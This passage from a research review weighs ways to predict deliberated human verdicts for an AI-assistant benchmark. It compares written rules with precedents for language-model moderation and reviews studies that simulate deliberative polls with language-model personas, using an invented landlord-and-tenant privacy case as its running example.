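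With the guidelines, disagreement on the five most disputed of the 50 items in each task fell by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity. Items chosen for their high disagreement would probably score somewhat lower the second time anyway. But other annotators, who got extra context instead of guidelines, showed no significant fall on the same items, so this probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Across all 50 items, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly.

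This experiment can't show whether the guidelines help on items that nobody has discussed, because the guidelines seem to have come from the workers' discussions of most or all of the 50 test items. The result over all 50 is still discouraging, because guidelines that don't help on average with the cases they came from are unlikely to do better on new ones.

Chen and Zhang read some of the guidelines to find out why. Some were too narrow, such as one that exempted statements about policies. Others were too vague, such as "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic." Annotators who disagree about whether a comment is toxic will often disagree about whether it is condescending.

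The study also doesn't show whether the guidelines lead annotators to the labels the group would have chosen. It measured whether annotators agreed with one another, and a clear rule can make everyone agree on an answer its writers would have rejected. The discussions produced guidelines but no group verdicts to compare the labels with.

The list of guidelines also grows with the number of items. Fifty items led to five or six guidelines, so 200 similar items might lead to about 20, which an annotator could still manage. A benchmark that ranges from tenancy to medicine would probably need far more. Chen and Zhang expected annotators to struggle to find the relevant guideline in a long list and suggested referring to past decisions instead, as they do in their later study.

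### Getting better rules out of a group

Later systems have people write rules while looking at concrete cases. In *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), students in two university courses decided which uses of generative AI to allow. They first discussed and voted on specific cases, then wrote or revised policies to fit those votes. This helps a group see whether its members disagree about the wording of a rule or about what should happen in the case. These policies had more support and consensus among the students than policies written with a system that wasn't organised around cases.

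*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) added a language model that follows the draft. Eight groups, with 22 experts in mental health or law in total, wrote rules for how an AI model should respond in their field and immediately tried them on realistic scenarios. A group could see when the model misapplied a rule and fix the rule while still together. The researchers found better collaboration and more novel policies than with a baseline system. Neither finding shows how often the model would reach the verdict the experts would have reached on a new scenario.

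*Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) tested written definitions on new items, but with individuals instead of groups. A participant started with a vague concept, such as "healthy food", and the system looked for borderline images, such as salads in creamy sauce. The participant labelled these and explained any disagreement with the model, and the system used this feedback to rewrite the definition. After about 45 minutes, a model used the definition to classify 200 images, and the participant then labelled the same images.

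The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines the share of flagged items that fit the definition and the share of fitting items that the model flags, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average F1 was 0.58 for healthy food and 0.59 for images promising unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. A model that got only the initial description scored 0.48 on both, and a model that elaborated the definition without human feedback scored 0.50 and 0.53. So people's reflections on borderline cases improved the model's answers on new ones. But the study had nine participants, and each applied their own definition. A rule that five people negotiated may not fit any of their views as closely.

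### Rules against cases with current models

The advantage of precedents over rules may be smaller with newer models and fuller rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with the best selection of past decisions. Only 2.7% of these posts, about 27, broke the rules, which is too few to distinguish two methods with such close scores. With the leading commercial models, using past decisions took about three times as much time and money as using the policy.

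Adding specific rules and exceptions to the names and descriptions of the forbidden categories roughly halved how often models flagged posts and improved F1 by up to 25%. A panel that writes only "respect people's privacy" therefore gives a model much less guidance than one that also states what the rule covers and what its exceptions are.

Models given the full policy still interpreted it differently. When two of them disagreed about whether a post was rude, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions. Two of the researchers labelled each post separately and a third settled their disagreements, so this reference standard wasn't deliberated either.

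Precedents don't help every model. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave two models, Jev and Laya, the five most similar past decisions while keeping the rules and possible answers the same. Jev generally became better at choosing the right rule and at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. With Laya, the precedents often changed only how many posts it flagged. The developer should check for this, since a model that has only become stricter could look better on a benchmark where most verdicts are "no".

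*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that, besides applying rules, moderation involves appeals, deliberation and interpreting what a community values now, whereas a model relies on past language. On this view, written rules can't replace the group that wrote them, because the group would have kept revising them as new cases came up.

### When the closest precedent points the wrong way

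In an invented example, a landlord asks an AI assistant to find a former tenant's new address so that he can return her deposit. He mentions that she moved out while he was away and has changed her phone number. A panel would probably notice that she may be hiding from him and decide that the assistant should refuse. The system retrieves five decided cases.

| Decided case | Similarity to the new case | Panel's verdict |
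|---|---|---|
| A landlord wants a former tenant's address to return her deposit | 0.94 | Help |
| A landlord wants a former tenant's address to forward her post | 0.91 | Help |
| A letting agent wants a former tenant's address to send a final bill | 0.88 | Help |
| A man wants the address of an ex-partner who has blocked him, to return her belongings | 0.71 | Refuse |
| A woman wants the address of a brother who has cut off contact | 0.66 | Refuse |

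All five cases are about finding somebody's address. The prompt in *Case Law Grounding* told the model that a past decision is relevant if the two cases share "some similarities", so a model that followed it might well select all five and help the landlord by three votes to two. A careful judge would reject the first three, because nothing in them suggested that the tenant was avoiding anybody, and would reach the right answer from the last two.

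If the system had retrieved only three cases, the careful judge could not have reached the right answer. The judge would have rejected all three, but the system would have applied the closest one anyway, and the verdict would still have been to help. A safer version would send the case to a real panel whenever no precedent applies.

An ordinary held-out test might not reveal the problem. If 3% of the benchmark's cases depended on a detail like this, a random sample of 50 would contain one or two of them on average, and none about one time in five.

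The developer could look for such errors by having each panel record the facts that its verdict depended on, such as "nothing suggests that she is avoiding him". A person or model would then check whether those facts also hold in the new case before using the precedent.

Pairs of cases that differ in one detail would test the method itself. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how to produce them. Experts name the features that matter, and a language model varies a set of starting cases along those features. A panel could judge the deposit case with and without the changed phone number. If its verdicts differed, a method that gave the same answer to both versions would be wrong on one. Twenty pairs would use 40 of the developer's 200 verdicts, and those 40 would have to stay out of the random sample used to estimate overall accuracy.

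The developer could also apply both rules and precedents to a new case. Following a rule against locating people who seem to be avoiding the user would mean refusing the landlord, while following the precedents would mean helping him, and because they conflict, the developer would send the case to a real panel. This works only if somebody has already thought of the rule, and the panels may never have discussed a case in which it mattered.

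## Can language models simulate the deliberation instead?

Rules and precedents carry over only what real panels have already considered, while a simulation would supply the missing discussion. The developer would create a few hundred persona agents, which are language models instructed to answer as a person with a given profile. The agents would discuss the landlord's request, and the developer would take their final vote as the predicted verdict. The method copies each stage of a deliberative poll.

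1. Write a profile for each agent, from census data or from the records of real survey respondents. A typical profile gives age, sex, region, occupation and party.
2. Ask each agent for its opinion in private. These answers stand in for first opinions.
3. Give the agents a briefing and ask again.
4. Divide them into groups of about six. Each agent in turn receives the transcript so far and adds a few sentences, for several rounds.
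5. Ask the question once more, in private, and count the answers.

The procedure needs no human participants, moderators or travel, so it could run on all 2,000 remaining cases. It would take a lot of computing at the scale of the largest replay described below, in which 498 agents each answer the survey five times and speak three times. That makes about 4,000 model calls per case, or 8 million for the benchmark.

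*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* sets two conditions for believing the result of a simulated deliberation. The agents' opinions should match those of the population and its main groups before the discussion, and the agents should respond to one another, so that their answers change because of the discussion.

### Agents as survey respondents

To test the first condition, the researchers had six models, including GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5, answer eight policy questions from two national surveys as 640 Korean personas. Each question offered two positions. The share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of real respondents who chose it by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

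The simulated majorities were often wrong too, and a yes-or-no verdict depends on which side has the majority, not on its exact size. On all eight questions, more than half of the real respondents preferred the first position. Across the six models, the personas' majority matched on only four to six of the eight, and guessing would match four on average. Some of the mismatches are excusable, because four of the human majorities were 56% or smaller, and the researchers had to derive the majorities by converting longer questionnaires into two-way choices.

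More detailed profiles did not solve the problem. With no profile, GPT-6-sol's answers were 41 points from the survey on average. Adding sex, age, education and region cut the gap to 30 points, but adding a whole life story left it at 31. The errors also changed direction from one question to the next. GPT-6-sol's personas overstated support for looser income limits on home loans by 45 points and understated support for tax benefits over cash payments for families by the same amount, so the developer could not fix the errors with a single correction learned from the 200 deliberated cases.

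Personas with similar profiles also gave much more similar answers than comparable real people did. With the original questionnaires for three of the environmental questions, two people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two GPT-6-sol personas. A simulated group therefore starts with much less disagreement to discuss.

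### Replaying the Shin-Kori poll

The same study then replayed a real deliberative poll. In 2017 South Korea had to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A citizens' panel took a survey, heard presentations and studied written materials, and took a second survey. The panel then deliberated for three days, took a final survey, and recommended resuming construction.

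The poll's organisers had published individual records from the first survey. The researchers drew 498 of these records to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. They built one agent from each record, using the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Each agent read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters, one for each side. The agents then debated in 83 groups of six for three rounds.

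The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side. The last two columns are for variants of the discussion stage, which are described in the next part.

| | Before information | After reading the arguments | After discussion | After monologue instead | After discussion with first opinion restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
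| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

Before the agents read anything, their support ranged from 29% to 89%. After the discussion, most agents favored halting construction in all six models, the opposite of the panel's verdict. The first-majority baseline gives the right verdict here, and a forecast of no shift misses the final figure by 2.2 points, compared with 10 to 29 points for the simulations.

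The panel's stable percentages leave out people with no opinion, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the first survey to 3.3% at the last. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming therefore rose from about 37% to 57%. Most of the change came from undecided people choosing a side, in roughly the same proportions as those who had already chosen. The simulations did not reproduce this consistently either. When agents could reserve judgment, 11% to 67% did so at the start, depending on the model.

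Where two groups of real respondents, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than five points at the first survey, the agents usually ranked them correctly by support for nuclear power (in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons), but they misjudged how strong that support was. On the eight policy questions, GPT-6-sol's personas got the direction of such differences right in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

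This is a single item, so it can't show how often simulated verdicts are wrong. Six models failing on one question is also weaker evidence than one model failing on six questions, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. The simulation also left out parts of the real deliberation. The agents had no expert presentations, no chance to question experts and no moderators, and their profiles held only five facts. These differences could explain why the agents did not shift as the panel did. Of these, only the short profiles might explain the agents' poor answers to the first survey, which came before the deliberation.

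### What happens when agents argue alone

Agents often change their answers during a simulated debate. In rooms that began evenly split on the Korean policy questions, 35% to 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides over three rounds. The agents might have changed their answers without the debate, so a transcript that looks like deliberation doesn't prove that the arguments persuaded them.

To check this, the researchers reran the discussions as monologues, in which each agent made the same number of contributions but saw only its own earlier ones. For five of the six models, the rooms ended up with almost the same number of agents on each side as after a discussion. In the Shin-Kori replay, the final share after monologues was within 9 points of the share after discussion for every model. Peers had some effect on individual rooms, mostly on the one policy question that divided GPT-6-sol's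 personas, but this effect largely disappeared in the averages.

The agents' starting positions also made little difference to where they finished. On six of seven policy questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms ended at similar positions whether all six agents had started on one side, all six on the other, or three on each. In the Shin-Kori replay, Qwen's agents began at 89% for resuming construction and GPT-4.1-mini's at 43%, yet they finished at 43% and 49% respectively. The agents seem to have drifted towards a position that depended mostly on the model and little on the people they represented.

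The stated source of an argument also mattered. Agents read an argument against their own position, and only its label varied. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 93% switched sides when the label described the argument as their own previous contribution, 75% when there was no label, 34% when the label named an expert as the source, and 18% when it named another participant. In every model, an argument attributed to another participant changed fewer answers than the same argument without a source, even though hearing from other participants is the main purpose of a real group discussion.

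Developers can try to keep agents tied to the people they represent by reminding them of their starting position. In the policy debates, adding one line to the prompt, "you support" followed by the position, cut the share of GPT-6-sol agents changing sides from 48% to 0%. In the other five models, the share fell from between 40% and 49% to between 1% and 15%. When the Shin-Kori agents received their real respondent's first answer in this way, five of the six models ended with a majority for resuming, which was the right verdict. But the agents mostly kept to the answer in the prompt. Even when it contradicted what an agent had answered after reading the summaries, the agent ended on the side given in the prompt 88% to 100% of the time. The simulation therefore mostly reproduced the first-majority baseline, which takes much less computation.

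A developer also cannot judge a simulation by reading its transcripts. Two other models scored the debates for justification, respect, concern for the common good and responsiveness. On every measure except concern for the common good, debates in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as those in which someone did.

### When the model already knows the result

Leakage is also a risk when researchers replay a well-known poll, because the result may already be in a model's training data. When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the Shin-Kori panel had recommended resuming construction.

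That knowledge would push the agents towards resuming, so it can't explain why they voted to halt. The researchers still tested for its influence by renaming the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2" and removing the date and the names of nearby places. No model came more than 2 points closer to the panel's final figure. GPT-6-sol, GPT-6-luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 moved 7 to 26 points further away, which would make sense if the real name had been helping them. GPT-6-luna's support for resuming fell from 69.5% to 43.2% at the first survey, before the agents had read any arguments.

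The disguise was only partial, since the summaries still mentioned the Fukushima accident, the 2016 Gyeongju earthquake and the exact cost of halting. A model could probably have identified the poll from these details. The developer's 200 cases avoid this problem as long as the verdicts stay offline until the test is over.

### Agents that only read the briefing

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested five models on the Dallas poll, America in One Room. They built a persona for each of the 526 participants from 13 attributes such as party, age, race, education and income. The models answered each question as a persona on a scale from 0 to 10, once without the briefing material and once with it, in separate calls. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for all 526 personas. The other four models answered 20 questions, three of them for only 100 personas.

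The main results concern five questions about "those people", meaning supporters of the opposing party. Four of the questions contain critical statements, such as "they just don't know enough", so a higher score usually means more hostility.

| | Average shift on the five questions | Wali and Tayyab's term |
|---|---|---|
| People in Dallas | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |
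| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |

A reversal is a shift in the opposite direction from people's, an overshoot is a shift in the same direction but too large, and rigidity is almost no shift. On these figures, the overshooting models shifted five to seven times as far as people did.

That multiple is probably too high. The fifth statement is that the other side "have good reasons", so agreeing with it more is a sign of less hostility. People's agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which the average counts as an increase in hostility. With that item's sign flipped, the average shift is −0.62 for people, −1.31 for Gemini and +0.53 for GPT-5.1. Gemini's shift is then about twice as large as people's, and GPT-5.1 still shifts in the opposite direction.

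When Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy material with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini each shifted by −0.75 on hostility to the other party, though these articles should have no bearing on it. Much of the opinion shift in such a test may therefore come from putting any long text before the question, as much of the movement in the Korean debates came from the agents' own contributions. A developer running a simulation should include an irrelevant briefing as a control, and subtract its effect or at least report it.

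Part of the gap may exist because the people in Dallas also spent a weekend in discussion, while the agents in the main test had only the briefing. In a smaller test that added responses from other agents, GPT-5.1's shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's overshoot nearly tripled, so simulated discussion didn't reliably close the gap.

For a benchmark about AI assistants, the 47 policy questions are more relevant than the five about partisan feeling. GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction to people on 12 of the 47, so they got the direction right on at most 35, or 74%. That could be useful, but Wali and Tayyab don't report whether the simulated majorities after the briefing matched the real ones, which is what an answer key needs, or how often the initial majority would have given the same answer. They ran their tests in December 2025 and January 2026. Newer models may do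 better, although the newer models in the Korean study were not obviously closer to people.

### Groups that agree too readily

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) describes the most carefully designed replay. It used a public collection of 500 online group discussions of the Wason card task, a logic puzzle. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people have to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The correct answer is to turn over the cards showing vowels and odd numbers, which few people work out alone.

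Shao used 400 groups to tune the simulation and held back the other 100. He preregistered the test, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the results. Each agent represented one real participant and started from the answer that person gave before the discussion. Without this "belief anchor", the agents would look wiser than the people they represented, because a current model can solve the puzzle by itself. The agents ran on one DeepSeek model in two modes, chat and reasoning.

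The outcome measured was full consensus, meaning every member finished with the same answer, right or wrong. This was hard to measure for people because about a fifth of the participants never posted a message. The collection records a silent member's answer as unchanged, which alone can keep a group from counting as having reached consensus.

| Share of groups reaching full consensus | People | Agents, chat mode | Agents, reasoning mode |
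|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups, silent members' answers carried forward | 24% | 86% | 96% |
| 98 groups, counting only answers that people submitted | 52% | 86% | 96% |
| 45 groups in which everybody posted | 51% | 85% | 96% |

The first row is the preregistered comparison. Shao chose the two fairer comparisons below it after seeing the data, but this is less of a concern than usual because both give a gap of about 34 points for chat mode and 44 for reasoning mode, and both correct for a problem that made the preregistered result look better than it should have. Forcing the agents to continue after they had agreed made almost no difference.

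To test whether the agents were remembering the famous answer, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" while keeping the logic the same. Groups in reasoning mode still reached consensus 99% of the time, but usually on a wrong answer. The share that agreed on the right answer fell from 84% to 25%, and the share that agreed on a wrong one rose from 12% to 74%. The groups' success on the ordinary version had apparently depended on familiarity with the puzzle.

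Shao also hid the agents' messages from one another. In chat mode, consensus fell from 87% to 31%, so the exchange mattered a great deal here, unlike in the Korean debates. In reasoning mode, consensus fell only from 100% to 91%, because most agents solved the familiar puzzle separately. Whether simulated participants influence one another evidently depends on the task and the model setting, so each new simulation needs a control in which participants cannot see one another's messages.

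These consensus rates matter most to a developer who records group consensus as the verdict. If half of the real panels would fail to agree on the landlord's request and the simulated ones nearly always agree, the answer key will contain a consensus verdict on a case that still divides people. A developer who records majority votes is less affected, but might still be tempted to treat a unanimous simulated vote as more reliable than a split one.

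However, a puzzle with a right answer is not much like a question about values. Shao ran the same kind of replay on a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups. This time the error went the other way, and the agents changed their opinions less readily than the students did. Five groups are too few to establish that pattern, and Shao presents it only as a description. But it is a reason not to apply a fixed discount on the assumption that simulated groups always agree too much.

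### Whether reasons and preferences line up

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, looks past the votes to how participants connect their reasons to their choices. His measure is the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue and then rank a few policy options. For each pair of participants *i* and *j*, one calculates two correlations, *ρ*(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ) for their ratings of the statements and *ρ*(*P*ᵢ, *P*ⱼ) for their rankings of the options. Each runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for the same ordering. Then

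DRI = 1 − 2 × (average over all pairs of |*ρ*(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ) − *ρ*(*P*ᵢ, *P*ⱼ)|).

Suppose two people discuss the landlord's request. Their views on the statements correlate at 0.8, but their rankings of the three options (help, help only with a court order, refuse) correlate at only 0.5. The gap is 0.3, so the DRI is 0.4. If the correlations after a discussion are 0.9 and 1, the gap is 0.1 and the DRI rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree about nearly everything can also score well, because people with opposite views should rank the options in opposite orders. For example, correlations of −0.8 and −1 give a DRI of 0.6.

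Flechtner ran 1,980 simulations, each with five agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, using 11 configurations of recent models. As a baseline, agents in a third of the runs answered the survey twice without deliberating. Agents given detailed instructions on how to deliberate improved their DRI by about 0.029 over the baseline, compared with 0.099 for the real assemblies. This means the average gap between the two correlations narrowed by about 0.015 among agents and 0.05 among people. The agents' gain was not statistically significant under the stricter tests. It was largest on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and negative on contested ones such as Swiss health care reform and begging in Uppsala.

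The agents' answers were again too alike. The average distance between two participants' survey responses was about 18.8 for people and 6.5 for agents. This distance shrank during deliberation for people but grew slightly for agents. Combining models from different companies raised the starting distance only to about 9.5.

In a pilot with 60 simulations, Flechtner gave the agents value profiles derived from clusters of real assembly members. This at first raised the distance between agents to 27.7, above the human level, but the DRI did not improve. Real participants had mostly come closer in the policies they preferred, while the agents came closer only in their ratings of the statements.

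All this is indirect evidence about verdicts, because a group can have a low DRI and still reach the same majority verdict as a human panel. Flechtner doesn't report how often the simulated groups favoured the same policy as the assemblies. His results mainly undermine the argument that a simulation can be trusted because it follows the same process as a real group. The agents' discussions scored almost as high as a human deliberative poll for respect and justification (2.94 against 2.98 on a scale of 0 to 4), but the agents' reasoning changed much less.

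### Models that came closer to a human verdict

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) judged 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had chosen 50 for oral presentation and rejected the other 50. Each model rated a paper from 1 to 10, and then the three exchanged short messages until they agreed on a rating.

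The three models' agreed ratings were closer to the human verdicts than the average of their initial ratings, as measured by the Brier score. The improvement was significant but small (an effect size of 0.25), and it persisted when each model rated the paper again in private. Unlike most of the persona studies, this one compared the final answers with real verdicts on many separate items, which is much closer to what the developer needs.

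Two further findings limit the advice one can draw from it. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from talking, so the benefit depended on combining different models. The average of Claude Haiku's own ratings was also more accurate than the mixed group's consensus. A different model was sometimes best in the other tasks, so a developer would not know in advance which one to use. However, 200 real verdicts would be enough to choose reasonably well.

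The papers were also easier to classify than a random sample of submissions. Papers chosen for oral presentation are the conference's top selections, and the set leaves out the borderline papers, on which reviewers are most likely to disagree. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues removed the author names but could not rule out that the models had seen the papers in training. They note that such exposure would affect the ratings both before and after discussion, so it is unlikely to account for the gain.

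*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defends simulation in another way, by training models to represent particular people. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2023 workshop version, so the work predates most current models despite its date. In a setting similar to the Habermas Machine, a mediating model drafts a group statement and revises it after the members' critiques. A digital representative writes what an absent person would have written.

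The paper's main contribution is to define a good representative by the outcomes it produces. Judging the model by how closely its text matches what the person would write is too strict in one way, because the wording often makes no difference to the outcome, and too lenient in another, because a small error in an early contribution can grow as the process continues. The proposed test runs the process once with the real people and once with their representatives, then compares how much each participant would like the two final statements. The score is the largest such difference over all the mediating procedures and preferences considered, so zero is perfect.

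In the landlord's case, a woman's representative would be perfect if its critique led the mediator to add the same condition about a court order, even if it used none of her phrases. Imitating her style would not make up for omitting the court order. The developer could apply this standard to a simulated panel, and it is better than judging whether the transcript is convincing.

Jarrett and colleagues report that fine-tuning language models into such representatives is feasible, using data from people in the UK who discussed political questions in this way. But the participants saw only the mediator's drafts, never one another's opinions or critiques, so the representatives did not have to reproduce the effect of a face-to-face argument. The training data also record what people wrote during the process, whereas a model that predicts deliberated verdicts would need to learn how their opinions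 differed afterwards.

### Why both sets of results can hold

The NeurIPS study tests whether discussion makes models more accurate, while the replays test whether models behave like people. An agent can become more accurate and less like the person it represents at the same time, as Shao's results show. On the ordinary card task, the members' average score improved in 85% of the agent groups in reasoning mode, compared with 41% of the human groups. Greater accuracy is desirable in a panel of reviewers, but a simulation of a panel that usually gets the puzzle wrong should usually get it wrong too.

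Simulated discussion might also help more with some kinds of verdict than others. It might help when people mostly change their minds because somebody points out a missed fact, and do little when they disagree about priorities. Whether a paper is good enough for a conference depends largely on what is in the paper, and three models can point out flaws to one another. Whether Koreans want to finish two reactors depends on how many people hold which priorities, which models can't learn by rereading the arguments. The landlord's request involves both kinds of judgment, because someone has to notice that the tenant may be hiding and then weigh her safety against the landlord's money.

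The groups also differed in composition. In the Korean debates, one model played all six people in a room, the arrangement that produced no gain in the NeurIPS study. Mixing models might help, but Flechtner's mixed groups were still only half as varied as human groups.

Language models still have some use in predicting how opinion shifts. When Hewitt and colleagues had people talk to chatbots, the participants' opinion shifts were associated with those in deliberative polls. The models' arguments apparently have some of the effect of a deliberation on real people, which suggests that the simulated listener is the weak part of a simulated deliberation.

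### What the developer could test

None of these studies seems to have compared simulated verdicts with real ones on a large number of deliberated value questions. The developer could do so with the 200 cases. Wali and Tayyab similarly recommend first running a small real poll in the relevant field, then simulating it with matched personas and using the result to decide whether to trust the model.

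The simulation has to beat the first-majority baseline. It should also beat the agents' own answers before any discussion, the sealed monologue, and the same model's answer to a single direct question, such as "what would a panel conclude after discussing this case?" The direct question takes 2,000 calls for the rest of the benchmark, compared with 8 million for the full simulation. If it is as accurate as the simulation, the personas and the debate add calls without improving accuracy.

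A simulation that failed this test could still be useful for its arguments. Over three rounds of the Korean debates, agents went from giving 2.3 distinct reasons on average to 4.1, and most gave reasons for both sides. The developer could run a few simulated discussions of each case, have a person read the reasons, and give the predictor any important ones that survey respondents missed, such as the possibility of a violent ex-partner. The Korean researchers suggest using simulations to find arguments, but they had no record of real participants' reasons, so they could not check whether the agents found the same ones.

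## Which items and groups are hardest to predict?

Any method the developer chooses will label some of the 2,000 remaining cases more reliably than others. Some cases are hard to predict because people have barely formed an opinion before the discussion, so a survey provides little information. Others are hard because the outcome depends on who speaks up and how well they argue, which nobody knows beforehand.

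### The average can stay still while people change places

Five invented people rate from 0 to 10 whether the AI assistant should help the landlord. The last two columns show two ways their ratings might look after a discussion.

| | First rating | After discussion A | After discussion B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Omar | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Ines | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Tom | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Rosa | 8 | 6 | 6 |
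| Average | 5.4 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| People above the midpoint | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In discussion A, everyone's rating changes and Omar and Ines swap sides, but the average and the majority stay the same. In discussion B, everyone's rating drops by two points, so the order of the ratings stays the same, but the verdict changes from yes to no.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call the reshuffling in discussion A opinion mixing. They measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, *τ*, which compares every pair of people and checks whether the one with the higher rating before the discussion still has the higher rating afterwards:

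*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Five people form ten pairs. Discussion A preserves the order of six pairs and reverses four, so *τ* is 0.2. Discussion B reverses none, so *τ* is 1.

The researchers applied this to Meta's Community Forums, two large online deliberative polls. The 2022 Forum, on bullying and harassment in the Metaverse (Meta's name for shared virtual spaces), had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 Forum, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants in four countries. Control groups answered the same surveys twice without briefing or discussion. The second row of the table gives *τ* as a share of pairs, and the third gives the number of items on which the variance of the ratings rose.

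| | 2022 participants | 2022 control | 2023 participants | 2023 control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median *τ* | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs in the same order both times | 62% | 65% | 66% | 69% |
| Items on which disagreement rose | 28 of 71 (39%) | 2 of 71 (3%) | 4 of 44 (9%) | 1 of 44 (2%) |

Deliberation increased mixing on 69 of the 71 items in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023, but the effect was small. Out of every 100 pairs, only about three more changed order among people who deliberated than among people who just took the survey twice. Most of the mixing therefore happens without deliberation, because people answer somewhat differently when asked again. This makes individuals hard to predict, but a benchmark needs only the group's answer.

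The rise in disagreement matters more for verdicts. In the control groups, ratings nearly always moved slightly closer together the second time. Deliberation also brought ratings closer together on most items, but it pushed them apart on 28 items in 2022, and the size of the change varied three times as much from item to item as in the control groups. A developer who records consensus verdicts therefore can't assume that discussion will bring people together. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the arguments people raise, the spread of their first opinions and how contestable the values are, but they did not test a rule for predicting which items will push people apart. Earlier research doesn't supply one either. In a review of eighty studies that they cite, about half the studies found more polarization after deliberation and about half found less.

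### Issues that people have not thought about yet

Salience, meaning how much attention an issue already gets, is one feature that a developer can check before any discussion. *Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment built into a weekend of deliberation in March 2002. The 133 participants, from the area around New Haven, Connecticut, discussed two local issues: whether the airport should offer more passenger flights, and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. Half the small groups began with the airport and half with revenue sharing, and everybody answered the survey before the weekend, after the first session and at the end. At the middle survey each half had discussed only one issue, so the halves could serve as control groups for each other.

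Opinion moved much further on revenue sharing than on the airport. On scales from −1 to 1, the average shift over the whole event was 0.106 for the airport, and 0.335 and 0.220 on two measures of opinion about revenue sharing. By the middle survey, the groups that had discussed revenue sharing had moved about 0.31 towards voluntary sharing and away from each town keeping its own revenue, while the other groups had hardly moved. On the airport, the two halves had shifted by 0.168 and 0.085, and the difference was not significant. Much of the airport shift probably came from the briefing materials and from conversations at home.

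A first-opinion baseline, which predicts that participants' initial preference will stand, would have been right about the airport and wrong about revenue sharing. Before the weekend, participants on average preferred local control to voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, but by the end they preferred sharing. Throughout, they favoured expanding the airport service over closing it.

Farrar and colleagues attribute this difference to salience. In the year before the poll, the region's most widely read daily newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Participants also knew more about the airport at the start. They answered 39% of the factual questions about it correctly, compared with 25% for revenue sharing. People who have already heard most of the arguments have less reason to change their minds over a weekend. But the researchers offered this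 explanation after seeing the results, and two issues can differ in many ways besides newspaper coverage.

A second study supports it with a different outcome. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used several deliberative polls to examine how people rank three or more options. In the landlord's case, the options might run from refusing, through helping only with a court order, to helping unconditionally. A person's ranking fits this order if they like an option less the further it is from their favourite. The ranking of someone who most wants to refuse, but whose second choice is to help unconditionally, does not fit. Deliberation raised the share of people whose rankings fit a common order, and more so on less salient issues. In New Haven, that share rose from 52% to 80% on revenue sharing, but only from 77% to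 81% on the airport.

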